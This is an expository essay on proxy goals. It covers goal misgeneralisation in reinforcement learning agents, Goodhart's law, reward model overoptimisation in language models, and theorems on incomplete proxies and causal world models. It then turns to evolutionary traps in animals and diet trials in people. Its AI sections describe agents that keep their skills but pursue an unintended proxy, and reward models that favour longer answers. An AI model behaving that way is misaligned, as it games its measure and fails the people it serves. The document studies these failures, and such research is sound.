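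An outer process has the same difficulty, as with the agent that saw only red doors in training. If two rules lead to the same actions in every case that comes up, the process can't select between them by their results, but the agent still ends up with one. Which one depends on the kinds of rule the process produces most readily, a tendency that machine learning researchers call inductive bias.

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained an agent to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze. "Go to the yellow thing" and "go to the line" were equally good rules in every training maze. The researchers then put the agent in mazes with a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. In the 102 trials where the line did not block the way to the gem, the agent went to the gem 89% of the time. The rewards had never favoured colour over shape, so its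 preference for colour presumably came from the network or the training method.

Langosco and colleagues expect this kind of bias to favour proxies over the intended goal, partly because proxies can be simpler, as Hubinger and colleagues also argued. A proxy may also be denser, meaning the agent encounters it more often and so gets more feedback from it.

### Four kinds of change

Rules that gave the same result in every past case can give different results when conditions change. This can happen in at least four ways, which the invented examples below illustrate.

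The cue that a rule relies on may stop predicting the value. Suppose a hiker has learned that a lit window in a mountain hut means the warden is in and serving soup. If the warden then installs a timer that turns on the lamp every evening, whether or not he is there, the lit window no longer indicates whether there is soup.

The cue may take values outside its old range. For example, a gardener who has always given each tomato plant between zero and two scoops of fertiliser may have found that each scoop adds about eight tomatoes. If *x* scoops really add 10x − x² tomatoes, her rule is accurate to within one tomato over that range. At ten scoops, the rule predicts 80 extra tomatoes, but the fertiliser adds none.

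A rule can fail when cases that used to be rare become common. A baker puts nuts in all his cakes because almost everyone likes them, and only one customer in 500 is allergic. He then wins a contract to supply an allergy clinic. His rule now fails because far more of the people he serves are allergic, even though nuts affect people just as they did before.

Finally, the same action may have new consequences. Drivers of older cars learned to pump the brake pedal on ice, which kept the wheels from locking. In a car with anti-lock brakes, which do this automatically, pumping the pedal usually makes the car take longer to stop.

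The gardener and the baker could in principle notice that something is unusual, since she has never used ten scoops before and he can count how many of his customers have allergies. A warning system that detected unfamiliar situations would help them both. It would not help the hiker, who has seen the lit window dozens of times, and it might not help the driver, because the ice and the pedal seem the same as in his old car.

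### Why the agent may not notice

An agent that pursues a proxy judges its own success by the proxy. A mouse that heads for the corner of a maze succeeds by its own standard when it gets there, whether or not it finds any cheese. A learner can correct itself only if it still receives a signal that measures the underlying value. If the reward itself is the proxy, even a Q-learner that keeps updating its stored values won't correct the mistake, because it gets the reward it expected, just as someone who eats a third slice of cake finds it as sweet as they expected.

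Even an agent that could observe the underlying value might not notice its regret, because regret depends on what the best policy would have achieved and the agent sees only the results of its own actions. For example, a hiker who turns back whenever the warden's window is dark never finds out whether the warden was inside. To find out, he would sometimes have to break his rule and knock.

An outside observer who keeps track of the underlying value is more likely to notice when a rule stops tracking it. If a baker judges his cakes only by their taste, his customers will still complain when the cakes make them ill.

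### The mouse and the cheese

In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) define this problem formally. They consider an agent that faces many situations, called levels, and compare an intended goal with a proxy goal. In their main example, each level is a maze, the intended goal is to reach a piece of cheese, and the proxy goal is to reach the top left corner, where the cheese usually is.

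They classify each maze by what happens if the mouse pursues the proxy as well as possible:

- A maze is **non-distinguishing** if every policy that is best for the proxy goal is also best for the intended goal.
- A maze is **C-distinguishing** if at least one policy that is best for the proxy goal falls more than C short of the best possible score on the intended goal.

A maze is non-distinguishing if the cheese lies in the corner or on the only path there, because a mouse heading for the corner will reach the cheese either way. If two equally short paths lead to the corner and the cheese lies on just one, the maze is distinguishing, because both paths are best for the proxy goal but one misses the cheese. A particular corner-seeking mouse may still happen to take the path with the cheese, so Abdel Sadek and colleagues use the full name "possibly proxy distinguishing".

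In a non-distinguishing maze, a mouse that pursues the proxy perfectly loses no reward, so only training in distinguishing mazes can discourage it from pursuing the proxy.

In a proxy-distinguishing shift, the share of C-distinguishing mazes rises from α in training to β in later use. All the other mazes are non-distinguishing. The shift is dangerous when α is close to zero and β is close to one.

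Training rarely finds the very best policy, so Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume that it may produce any policy whose average score is within ε of the best. Scores run from 0 to 1. They then prove that if

α ≤ ε

training could produce a policy that is best for the proxy goal in the later mazes and falls more than βC short of the best possible score on the intended goal.

In the proof, a policy that pursues the proxy everywhere loses nothing in non-distinguishing mazes and at most 1 in each distinguishing maze, so its average loss in training is at most α. Since α is no greater than ε, the policy may pass training. In later use, a share β of the mazes are distinguishing, and the policy can lose more than C in each of them.

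Suppose, with invented numbers, that the cheese is away from the corner in 1% of training mazes and in 90% of later ones. A mouse scores 1 if it gets the cheese and 0 otherwise, however long it takes. The corner-seeking mouse never finds the cheese by accident. Any policy that scores within 2% of the best passes training.

| | Training mazes | Later mazes |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese away from the corner | 1% | 90% |
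| Score of the corner-seeker | 0.99 | 0.10 |
| Score of the cheese-seeker | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The corner-seeker's regret is 0.01 in training, which is within the tolerance of 0.02. In later mazes, its regret is 0.90.

A stricter tolerance would help, but it might not be enough. If training accepted only policies within 0.5% of the best, it would reject a mouse that always ran to the corner. But it could still accept a mouse that went to the cheese in half of the distinguishing mazes, perhaps those where it could see the cheese from the start, and to the corner in the rest. This mouse would score 0.995 in training, but only 0.55 in later use if it still saw the cheese in half of the distinguishing mazes. The drop is large because distinguishing mazes are 90 times as common in later use as in training (β/α = 90).

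The theorem shows only that training can produce a corner-seeker. The cheese-seeker also meets the tolerance and scores higher. Abdel Sadek and colleagues deliberately leave out inductive bias, which would decide between the two. In their experiments, this bias seems to have favoured the corner, since agents trained by a standard method kept misgeneralising until the cheese was away from the corner in around 10% of training mazes. They also prove that a different training objective, minimax regret, protects against this failure if training comes close to achieving it.

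### Lost skill and the wrong goal

A mouse that does badly in new mazes may have lost its skill at finding its way around, so that it bumps into walls or goes round in circles. Or it may run to the empty corner without a wrong turn. Machine learning researchers call this second failure goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent keeps its skills in new conditions but uses them for a goal other than the intended one.

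Langosco and colleagues propose using the agent's behaviour to tell these failures apart. They compare how probable its path would be if it were pursuing some goal with how probable it would be if it were following an arbitrary policy. If the agent scores badly and its path is better explained by pursuit of a goal, they count the failure as goal misgeneralisation.

Suppose the direct route to the corner passes ten junctions, each with two ways to go. If every policy is equally likely, a mouse following an arbitrary one takes the whole route with probability (1/2)^10, or about 0.001. A mouse that wants to reach the corner and chooses correctly 95% of the time takes it with probability 0.95^10, or about 0.6. An observer who thought beforehand that the corner was one of 100 equally likely goals would multiply this by 1/100 and get 0.006. That is still about six times the probability for an arbitrary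 policy, even before counting other goals that would lead the mouse the same way.

This test can support the idea that the mouse has some goal without showing which one. A mouse that always went up or left when it could might take the same path as one that wanted to reach the corner. To tell them apart, the observer would need a maze where reaching the corner requires going down or right for a while.

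According to Langosco and colleagues, goal misgeneralisation needs two conditions. The training environment has to be varied enough for the agent to learn general skills, since otherwise it may memorise sequences of moves. A proxy also has to correlate with the intended goal in training but not afterwards. Langosco and colleagues consider both conditions common, because most real tasks need varied training and most complex environments contain many proxies. The two conditions are not sufficient, though, and the researchers think whether misgeneralisation occurs depends mainly on the agent's inductive bias.

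They also suggest that a wrong goal may be more dangerous than lost skill. An incompetent agent causes accidents, while a competent one with the wrong goal can use its abilities to bring about very bad outcomes. The two failures also call for different remedies. A mouse that gets lost would do better if it navigated better, but the same improvement would just help a corner-seeker reach the corner sooner. In the video game CoinRun, an agent skilfully avoided obstacles but ran past the coin that had earned it rewards in training.

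### Goodhart's law

An agent can also bring about the new conditions itself. If it always picks the option that scores highest on the proxy, it will tend to reach situations where the proxy is higher than it ever was while the rule was forming. For example, the gardener could go from two scoops of fertiliser to ten just because she wanted more tomatoes.

In a 1975 paper on monetary policy, the economist Charles Goodhart wrote that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". People now use "Goodhart's law" for many cases in which pursuing a measure makes it a worse guide to the underlying value. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways this can happen: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial.

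**Regressional Goodhart** happens because a proxy is never a perfect measure. Whoever selects for the proxy also selects for its errors. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of choosing basketball players by height alone. Height goes with ability, but the tallest candidate is probably not the best player. In the simplest model, the proxy M is the underlying value V plus a random error:

M = V + error

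If V and the error both follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with an average of zero and the same spread, an option with M = 4 has an expected V of 2 and an expected error of 2.

This does not require any change in conditions, since an option with M = 4 was always worth 2 on average. An agent that knows how large the errors tend to be can correct its expectations, but it still can't tell which option has the highest V. Choosing a higher M is still worthwhile because expected V rises with M.

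Optimising a proxy can stop being worthwhile if very large errors, meaning gaps between the proxy and the goal, are common enough. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) finds only a weak effect when errors follow a normal distribution. When extreme errors are much more common than extreme values of the goal, the proxy and the goal can become negatively correlated among the options that score highest on the proxy.

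An invented example shows why the distribution of errors matters. An employer scores job candidates, whose quality is spread evenly from 0 to 10. The score normally equals the candidate's quality, but a fault gives one candidate in 1,000 a random score between 100 and 200. If the employer hires the top scorer out of ten, the fault rarely matters, and the average quality of the person hired is about 9. If she uses the same score to choose from 10,000 candidates, she almost certainly hires someone whose score was faulty, and the average quality falls to 5.

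**Extremal Goodhart** happens when an agent pushes a proxy to values where its old relationship with the goal no longer holds. Manheim and Garrabrant describe two causes. The rule may have been an approximation, like the gardener's estimate of eight tomatoes per scoop, which ignored a term that hardly mattered at low doses. Or the rule may have been correct in its old range, but the world works differently outside it. For example, an instrument may measure wind accurately up to the speed it was built for and read too low above that. *Embedded Agency* compares this with the difference between estimating values inside a known range and estimating beyond it. An agent can expect regressional errors and allow for them, but an abrupt change at the edge of its experience is harder to anticipate.

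**Causal Goodhart** happens when an agent's intervention changes the relationship between the proxy and the goal. A teacher who alters the records raises her pupils' grades without teaching them anything, and the grades no longer depend on what the pupils know. A less obvious example is a company that builds windmills wherever the wind is strongest. If it builds many in one area, the windmills slow the wind there, and the measurements it relied on no longer apply.

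*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) describes how this separation could affect language models. Developers often train a second model, called a reward model, to predict how highly people would rate an answer. If informative answers tend to be both longer and better, the reward model may learn to score long answers highly. If developers then use it to select among answers, they will get longer ones that are no more informative.

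**Adversarial Goodhart** involves another agent with different goals. According to a popular story that may not be true, British officials in colonial India paid a reward for dead cobras, so people bred cobras to kill for the money. The number of dead cobras had been a reasonable proxy for safety only while nobody had a reason to breed cobras. An agent can also exploit someone else's measure without being paid a reward. For example, an applicant who knows that a college selects by test scores can study only for the test.

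These variants can occur together, and some don't require the agent to misunderstand anything. Manheim and Garrabrant point out that building windmills could weaken the relationship between the old measurements and the goal even if the builder knew exactly how windmills affect the wind.

### When an incomplete goal does unlimited harm

Some proxies go wrong because they leave out part of what matters. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a person who cares about several features of the world, such as content diversity and community well-being on a social media site. Limited resources force trade-offs among these features. The person gives a robot a proxy goal that includes only some of them, and the robot maximises this proxy.

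In one example, a system that recommends content affects four features: advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The person's utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares can't exceed 100. The designers include only revenue and engagement quality in the proxy because the other two are harder to measure.

Suppose, with invented starting values, that revenue and engagement begin at 1 each, and diversity and well-being at 7 each. The system gradually shifts resources towards the two features in its proxy:

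| | Revenue and engagement | Diversity and well-being | Proxy | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 each | 7 each | 2 | 16 |
| Midway | 5 each | 5 each | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.1 each | 0 each | 14.1 | 14.1 |

For the first half of this process, the proxy works well because the person gains more from extra revenue and engagement than they lose in diversity and well-being. Utility reaches its maximum of 20. After that, each further increase in the proxy makes the person worse off, and they end up with less utility than they started with. Someone who checked only during the first half would conclude that the proxy was good.

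The damage in this example is limited because pushing diversity and well-being below zero would not free any more resources. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove a stronger result for worlds in which every decrease in one feature makes room for an increase in another. In these worlds, a robot that keeps improving the proxy will eventually bring the person's utility to or below any given level, however low, if at least one feature missing from the proxy can fall far enough. This holds for every incomplete proxy that rises with each feature it includes, whatever method the robot uses to improve it.

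The result holds only if the robot pushes the proxy as high as it will go and the person never changes the proxy or stops the robot. The missing feature must also be able to get much worse than it is now, because otherwise neglecting it can do only limited harm.

The remaining condition is, roughly, that changing the world far enough in any direction must either be impossible or leave the person worse off. This is often true when each further gain in a feature is worth less to them, or uses up more resources, than the one before. It fails if two features are always worth the same and the robot can always exchange one for the other at a constant rate, because the person then loses nothing however far the robot raises one and lowers the other. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also show that the harm disappears if the robot leaves the features missing from the proxy exactly as they were and the proxy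 values the rest correctly.

A proxy can cause serious harm even if it leaves nothing out. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) studies a proxy that gives a small reward for reaching an instrumental goal, meaning one that matters only as a means to something else. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a final goal gives a reward of 100 but takes 1,000 steps to reach each time, so pursuing it averages 0.1 per step. To encourage progress, a designer adds a reward of 5 for every step spent at a halfway point. This is only a twentieth of the reward for the final goal, but the agent can collect it on every step. Staying at the halfway point therefore gives 50 times as much reward per step as pursuing the final goal, so the agent stays there and never reaches the final goal.

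### Why robust agents need causal knowledge

To predict what would happen once a timer controlled the lamp, the hiker needed to know why the light and the warden went together. He had seen only that they did, which fitted both the idea that the warden turned on the lamp and the idea that the lamp attracted the warden. If a timer turns on the lamp, the first idea implies that the warden is no more likely to be in, and the second implies that he will soon arrive.

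Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, prove that if any agent has low regret under a large set of distribution shifts, an observer could use the agent's choices alone to reconstruct an approximate causal model of everything that affects its utility. A causal model is a diagram with arrows from causes to effects, together with the probability of each effect given its causes. The paper treats a distribution shift as an intervention that changes one or more variables from outside. The reconstruction becomes more accurate as regret falls, and it is exact if the agent always makes the best choice.

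The proof works by looking for the point where the agent changes its mind. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the hiker has to decide at home whether to climb to the hut. He gains 1 if he climbs when the warden is in or stays home when the warden is out, and nothing otherwise. The warden is normally in with a probability p, which the observer does not know. Now a hiking club intervenes. With a probability q, it orders the warden to stay in the hut, and otherwise it leaves him alone. The chance that he is in becomes:

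q + (1 − q)p

The hiker knows q and should climb when this chance is above one half. If the observer raises q gradually and sees him start to climb at q = 0.375, she can set the expression equal to one half and find that p = 0.2.

A hiker who makes small mistakes reveals slightly less to the observer. If he doesn't climb until q = 0.4, the observer will estimate p as 0.17 instead of 0.2. His regret is never more than 0.04, so he still needs a fairly good idea of how often the warden is in.

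The observer can repeat this with interventions on other variables. *summary of robust agents learn causal world model* explains more generally that an agent whose utility stays high despite disturbances must take into account whatever directly affects its utility, whatever affects those things, and so on.

The theorem has several assumptions:

- The agent's decision doesn't change the parts of the environment that affect its utility. The hiker's choice, for example, has no effect on whether the warden is in.
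- Some change in the environment would change which policy is best. If one policy were best everywhere, the agent could follow it without knowing anything.
- The agent has low regret under interventions on every variable in the environment, and under random mixtures of them.
- The environment isn't one of a few finely balanced exceptions in which a variable affects utility without ever affecting its average.

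Richens and Everitt also assume that the agent knows which shift has occurred. This makes their result stronger, since an agent that had to identify the shift itself would need at least as much knowledge. They expect an agent that copes with fewer shifts to have learned only part of the causal model.

A simple heuristic can therefore do very well without causal knowledge if it meets only a few kinds of shift. The theorem applies to agents that cope with nearly all shifts, and it doesn't show how they store what they know. In principle, such an agent could have a huge table listing the right action for every shift, and an observer could still work out the causal model from it.

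Richens and Everitt point out that data from one set of conditions usually can't show which of two related variables causes the other, unless the learner makes further assumptions or sees what happens after an intervention. The hiker couldn't have learned whether the lamp attracted the warden just by watching the hut on ordinary evenings.

Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025) relax some of these assumptions in *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation*, which extends the result to agents whose actions affect the environment, such as a robot that moves tools around a factory.

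Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove a related result about agents that can achieve many goals in a single, unchanging environment. Some of these goals require a sequence of up to n steps. An observer gives the agent a choice between two goals, such as making an action succeed at most k times out of a fixed number of attempts or making it succeed more often than that. The agent's first move reveals which goal it treats as more likely to succeed, and the observer varies k to find where its choice changes. This gives an estimate of the probability P that the action succeeds, with an error of at most:

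√[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))]

Here δ is the agent's maximum failure rate compared with the best possible agent. If P is 0.5, δ is 0.1 and n is 101, the error is at most about 0.07. With n = 10,001, it is at most about 0.007. Longer goals require a more accurate model because small errors about each step would add up. Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent pursuing only the immediate results of its next action can be optimal even if its choices reveal no such model.

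Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extends this result to agents that sometimes choose at random and to environments they can't fully observe. An agent therefore can't avoid needing a model by randomising, although the model estimated from such an agent is less accurate. *Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs* (2026) describes how an agent could plan with a causal model when it doesn't know which shift has occurred. The agent tracks the probability of each possible shift along with that of each possible state of the world.

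An agent with an accurate model can still pursue an unintended goal. Richens and Everitt prove that a causal model is enough to work out a good policy for any goal that depends on the model's variables, so a mouse that knew exactly how its mazes worked could use that knowledge to reach either the cheese or the corner.

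## Evolved rules that misfire in animals and people

Sea turtles hatch at night and crawl towards the brightest part of the horizon, which for most of their history was the sea. On a built-up beach the brightest lights are often inland, so hatchlings crawl away from the water, and many dry out or are eaten. Biologists call this an evolutionary trap, in which a formerly reliable cue leads an animal to a harmful choice even though a better one is available.

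An ecological trap is an evolutionary trap that affects an animal's choice of where to settle or breed. Indigo buntings, for example, nest where woodland meets open ground. They prefer the abrupt edges that people create by clearing land, but predators also travel along those edges and take more of the nests there.

### How a cue sets off a response

An animal that hears a rustle can't be sure what made it. Signal detection theory, which biologists borrowed from engineering and psychology, treats the animal as having a threshold: it runs if the cue is stronger than a certain level and goes on feeding if it is weaker. Trimmer, Ehlman and Sih (2017), in *Predicting behavioural responses to novel organisms*, give the formula for the best threshold, which in simplified notation is the cue strength x at which:

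P(x | danger) / P(x | safe) = [(1 − p) / p] × [cost of a false alarm / cost of a missed predator]

The left side is how many times more likely a cue of that strength is when there is a predator than when there isn't one. On the right, p is the share of encounters that are dangerous. The threshold is therefore high if predators are rare, and low if failing to notice one is very harmful.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a hare hears 100 rustles and that predators cause 10 of them. Running from a harmless rustle loses the hare one meal, and ignoring a predator does as much damage as losing nine meals. Harmless rustles are nine times as common, but ignoring a predator is nine times as harmful, so the two factors cancel (9 × 1/9 = 1). The hare should therefore run whenever a predator is more likely than a harmless source to make a sound that loud. If loudness follows a bell curve with a standard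 deviation of 1, averaging 0 for harmless sources and 2 for predators, the hare should run from any sound louder than 1. It will then run from 84% of the predators and 16% of the harmless rustles.

Then a walking path opens, and a hundred harmless hikers also pass, sounding exactly like predators. The table gives the hare's total losses, measured in meals.

| | Before the path | After the path |
|---|---|---|
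| Run from sounds louder than 1 | 29 | 113 |
| Never run | 90 | 90 |

The hare's old rule now costs it more than having no rule, because it runs from 84 of the hikers.

This example assumes that missing a predator is only as bad as losing nine meals. If it were as bad as losing 90, the best threshold would be low enough for the hare to run from 56% of harmless rustles even before the path opened. Frequent false alarms therefore don't prove that a rule has gone wrong. Unless the hare could learn to tell hikers from predators, it would also do best to keep running from hikers, at almost exactly its old threshold, even though it would lose a great many meals.

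Trimmer and colleagues then simulated an animal whose threshold for hiding depends on its energy reserves. It loses a unit of energy when it hides, gains one when it forages, and reproduces when it has stored enough. They introduced harmless newcomers that looked dangerous, such as tourists, and kept the animal's old thresholds. More animals died because they hid too often, ran low on energy, and then had to feed when real predators were about. Reproduction could fall even more than lifespan. The losses were especially large for animals that had previously found it easy to tell danger from safety.

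New predators that look harmless cause the opposite mistake. Ehlman, Trimmer and Sih (2019), in *Prey Responses to Exotic Predators*, found in a similar model that prey respond poorly to a predator unlike the ones they know, and that prey whose past predators were easy to tell from harmless animals can again be worse off. Animals can also overlook something useful, such as a good new food. *Enhancing the ecological realism of evolutionary mismatch theory* (2021) extends the theory to such cases by letting an animal ignore a new object as well as approach or avoid it.

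The simple formula implies that prey should respond more readily to signs of danger as predators become more common, but Trimmer, Ehlman and colleagues show in *The erroneous signals of detection theory* that in many biological situations they should respond less. The formula treats the consequences of each mistake as fixed, whereas an animal surrounded by predators loses less by being caught, because it can expect a shorter life anyway, and it still has to eat.

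Nor can a biologist always predict how animals will fare just by knowing that their old behaviour was the best available, since different mechanisms can produce the same behaviour. Trimmer, Barrett and colleagues (2019), in *Rapid environmental change in games*, use a contest over food in which "hawks" fight each other, while "doves" share with other doves and give way to hawks. If the food is worth 1 and losing a fight costs 2, the stable outcome is hawkish behaviour half the time, and every animal averages 0.25. Then the food's value drops to 0.5:

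| How the animals came to behave as hawks half the time | Average payoff after the drop |
|---|---|
| Half of them are always hawks | −0.125 for hawks, 0.125 for doves |
| Each chooses at random every time | 0 |
| Each adjusts its aggression to the food it sees | 0.19 |

Adjusting can leave the group worse off. If the food's value rises to 1.5 instead, the animals that adjust fight more often and average 0.19, while a population that stayed half hawkish would average 0.5.

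### Exaggerated models, beer bottles and asphalt

Niko Tinbergen, one of the founders of the study of animal behaviour, used models to find out which cues animals respond to. Herring gull chicks beg for food by pecking at the red spot on a parent's bill. In experiments that Tinbergen and Albert Perdeck published in 1950, a thin red rod with three white bands drew more pecks than a realistic model of a gull's head. Tinbergen also described oystercatchers that were offered an egg of normal size, a gull's egg and a model egg twice as long as the gull's. They most often tried to sit on the giant egg.

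Biologists call a cue of this sort a supernormal stimulus because it produces a stronger response than the natural object. The cue is outside the range in which the response evolved. No oystercatcher had ever lost chicks by preferring eggs that were too large, so selection had not set an upper limit on the preference. The experiments show clearly which cues trigger the response, but they don't measure any harm, and a chick loses very little by pecking at a rod for a minute.

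Darryl Gwynne and David Rentz reported a more harmful mistake in 1983. In Western Australia they saw male jewel beetles trying to mate with discarded beer bottles. The females are large and brown, with dimpled wing cases, and the bottles were brown glass with rows of small bumps near the base. Gwynne and Rentz put four bottles on open ground. Within half an hour two had attracted beetles, and they saw six males in all. The males stayed on the glass until someone removed them, and ants were biting one of them. A wine bottle of a different brown attracted none.

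*Comparative cognition for conservationists* treats the beetles as an example of miscategorisation. Animals group new things with familiar things that look similar. This helps them avoid a new predator that resembles a known one, but harms them when they mistake floating plastic for prey. The beetle experiment shows that males will respond to a bottle, but it was too small and too short to show whether they prefer bottles to females or how many matings the bottles prevented.

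The evidence about mayflies is stronger. Adult mayflies live for a few days at most, and must find water to lay their eggs in. Light reflected off water is horizontally polarised, meaning its waves vibrate mostly in the horizontal plane, and mayflies can see this. In the 1990s György Kriska, Gábor Horváth and Sándor Andrikovics watched them lay eggs on a dry asphalt road near a stream in Hungary. When the researchers laid sheets of different materials on the road, mayflies swarmed over shiny black plastic, which polarises light strongly. They mostly ignored shiny white plastic and aluminium foil, which are brighter but don't polarise light in the same way. So brightness and shine alone could not explain the attraction.

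Asphalt and dark glass can polarise light more strongly than a stream, which makes them supernormal stimuli for aquatic insects. *The influence of potential stressors on oviposition site selection and subsequent growth* notes that eggs laid on these surfaces die. A mayfly cannot learn from this because it never sees what happens to its eggs.

### Grebes that follow last year's evidence

A longer-lived animal could learn from a bad season, but the rule it learns by can also fail. One common rule is win-stay/lose-switch, in which an animal returns to a breeding site where it did well and leaves one where it did badly. Kloskowski (2021), in *Win-stay/lose-switch, prospecting-based settlement strategy may not be adaptive*, used records from 1996 to 2014 to study how well this rule worked for red-necked grebes, diving birds, nesting on fish ponds in eastern Poland.

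Fish farmers stock some of these ponds with carp fry about 3 mm long. Grebes find little to eat there in spring, but by late June the fish are 60 to 70 mm long and the chicks have plenty of food. Other ponds get year-old carp, mostly 110 to 160 mm long. Adult grebes can catch the smaller ones, which makes these ponds attractive in spring. By the time the chicks hatch, though, the fish are too large for them and have depleted the insects and amphibians the chicks could have eaten instead. Many broods die. The grebes showed little or no preference between the two kinds of pond.

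Grebes moved in 33 of 40 cases after a season on a poor pond, but in only 12 of 53 after a season on a good one. Those leaving poor ponds chose sensibly by last year's evidence, since 25 of the 33 new ponds had been good the year before. Observers saw 16 birds from poor ponds visit other ponds during or just after the breeding season, and 13 of these nested the next year on a pond they had visited.

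But the farmers often changed the fish between years, and 26 of the 33 new ponds turned out to be poor, while 18 of the 33 ponds that the birds had abandoned became good. If all 33 birds had stayed, 18 of them would have had a good pond instead of seven. The rule also failed grebes that had done well. Seven good ponds became poor, and their residents all came back and raised no young.

Other grebes had probably not driven these birds off the poor ponds, because 27 of the 33 abandoned ponds stood empty the following year. Kloskowski thinks the rule suits natural lakes, where food changes less from year to year and last summer's supply may predict this summer's better than anything a bird can see in spring. The farmers' rotation made the grebes' knowledge of good ponds unreliable, but it was irregular, so the rule sometimes worked and was hard to unlearn. To escape the trap, a grebe would have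 to learn that plentiful medium-sized fish in April mean hungry chicks in June, and turn down food it could catch.

The sample is small (93 decisions by 53 marked birds or pairs), and some grebes may have left for better places outside the study area. Kloskowski doubts that they did, because good natural habitat is scarce in the region.

Many species learn to avoid such traps if the first mistake doesn't kill them. Poisonous cane toads have spread across northern Australia since people introduced them in 1935. Jonathan Webb and colleagues found in 2008 that planigales, tiny marsupials that hunt insects and frogs, attacked toads at first, usually survived, and soon left them alone. The northern quoll, a larger relative, often dies from its first toad. Stephanie O'Donnell and colleagues therefore fed captive quolls small dead toads containing a drug that causes nausea. In their 2010 trial,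 trained quolls survived longer after release than untrained ones.

Selection can remove a harmful preference, but it may take a long time. In *Trapped by habitat choice*, Mortier and Bonte (2020) bred spider mites under different selection regimes for ten generations. At the end, the mites still chose cucumber over tomato, although that choice had become maladaptive.

### Telling a trap from a sound choice

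Bruce Robertson and Richard Hutto argued in 2006 that demonstrating an ecological trap requires showing that animals prefer the worse habitat, or like it as much as the better one, and that those that choose it survive or breed less well. Courtois, Garant and colleagues (2021) used this kind of design in *Nonideal nest box selection by tree swallows breeding in farmlands*. They followed tree swallows in a network of 400 nest boxes in Quebec for ten years, identified which features the birds preferred, and compared these with how well the birds bred.

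To find out why the animals choose badly, an experimenter can change the cue and leave everything else alone, as Kriska and colleagues did with their plastic sheets, and see whether the behaviour changes too. Researchers also have to check that the cue used to be reliable and that the animals could have had the better option. For example, a weak bird that nests in a poor wood because stronger birds hold the good one has made a sound choice.

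Some behaviour looks irrational only because the experimenter has a different problem in mind from the one the animal faces. Economists often assume that adding an unavailable option should not change a person's choice among the others. In *Phantom decoys alter perceived missed opportunity costs and increase risky foraging decisions*, Parker, Price and colleagues (2026) tested wild house mice with balls of peanut butter, oats and honey in steel shakers, which the mice could smell but not reach. In nine outdoor enclosures, they set out trays of seeds buried in sand, some under plant cover and some in the open, where a mouse would normally be in more danger. Half the feeding patches in each enclosure had shakers beside the trays. In the morning, the researchers counted the remaining seeds.

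Mice left more food in the open trays than in the covered ones at patches without shakers, but this difference disappeared at patches with them. The odds that a seed remained in an open tray were 51% lower where there was a shaker, while shakers made no detectable difference in covered trays. If the smell had merely attracted mice to the patch, they should have eaten more from every tray.

Parker and colleagues suggest that the mice took the smell as a sign of accessible food nearby. Outside an experiment, food often occurs in clumps, so a ripe fruit that is out of reach may have others nearby, and it makes sense to search the area thoroughly and accept more risk. They call this explanation plausible but didn't test it. In the enclosures, the smell predicted no extra food and fences kept predators out, so the experiment can't show whether the mice's response would raise or lower their fitness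 in the wild. Finding out would require measuring how often inaccessible food in natural surroundings has accessible food near it, and how many mice die while looking for it.

The same researchers also tried to use the effect to trap mice in crop fields. They estimated that the odds of catching a mouse were 96% higher at traps with a shaker beside the entrance than at traps baited only with wheat, though the evidence for this was weak. Traps with the shaker inside did about as well, so the smell may simply have drawn mice in.

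### Diet trials

Søgaard Jørgensen, Jansen and colleagues (2024) point out in *Evolution of the polycrisis* that writers on human behaviour usually use the term "evolutionary mismatch", while writers on other species refer to "traps". They also propose judging human traps by their effect on well-being as well as on survival and reproduction.

Mismatch explanations are easy to invent after the fact, because one can imagine a past in which almost any trait that causes trouble today was helpful. *The evolution of personality disorders* attributes the obesity epidemic to an old craving for fat and carbohydrates. It also suggests that hyperactivity and wandering attention might have been useful in hostile surroundings before compulsory schooling turned them into a disorder. Tooby and Cosmides's complaint about hidden fitness advantages applies equally to stories about advantages that have since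 been lost.

*Evolutionary Mismatch and How To Evaluate It* (Lloyd, Rao and colleagues, 2024) explains how to test claims that a trait misfires because its environment has changed, and what evidence those claims need. *Mismatch Resistance and the Problem of Evolutionary Novelty* (Egeland, 2024) adds that many traits remain useful in environments radically unlike those they evolved in. An explanation based only on how much the environment has changed would wrongly predict that these traits fail too.

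Food is the human example that researchers have tested most directly. In the best-known trial, published in 2019 by Kevin Hall and colleagues at the US National Institutes of Health, twenty adults lived in a research hospital for four weeks. They ate ultra-processed food, made largely from refined ingredients and additives, for two weeks and minimally processed food for the other two, in random order. Both diets offered the same amounts of calories, sugar, fat, fibre and salt, and people could eat as much as they liked. They ate about 500 more calories a day on the ultra-processed diet, gaining 0.9 kg on it and losing 0.9 kg on the minimally processed one.

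In a smaller Japanese trial by Shoko Hamano and colleagues (2024), nine overweight men ate about 800 more calories a day on ultra-processed food. Samuel Dicken and colleagues (2025) had 55 adults in England eat minimally processed and ultra-processed diets at home for eight weeks each, with both diets following national guidelines on healthy eating. Participants lost about 2% of their weight on the minimally processed diet and 1% on the ultra-processed one. Nutritional make-up evidently matters as well as processing.

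These trials support the claim that human appetite fails to match intake to need when certain foods are plentiful. They give less support to the popular explanation that people overeat modern food because evolution made them love its taste. Hall's participants rated the two diets as equally pleasant, but they ate the ultra-processed meals faster, and the solid food in those meals had nearly twice as many calories per gram. In a 2022 experiment by Pey Sze Teo and colleagues, people ate about a quarter fewer calories at lunch when the food was harder and took longer to chew, whether or not it was ultra-processed.

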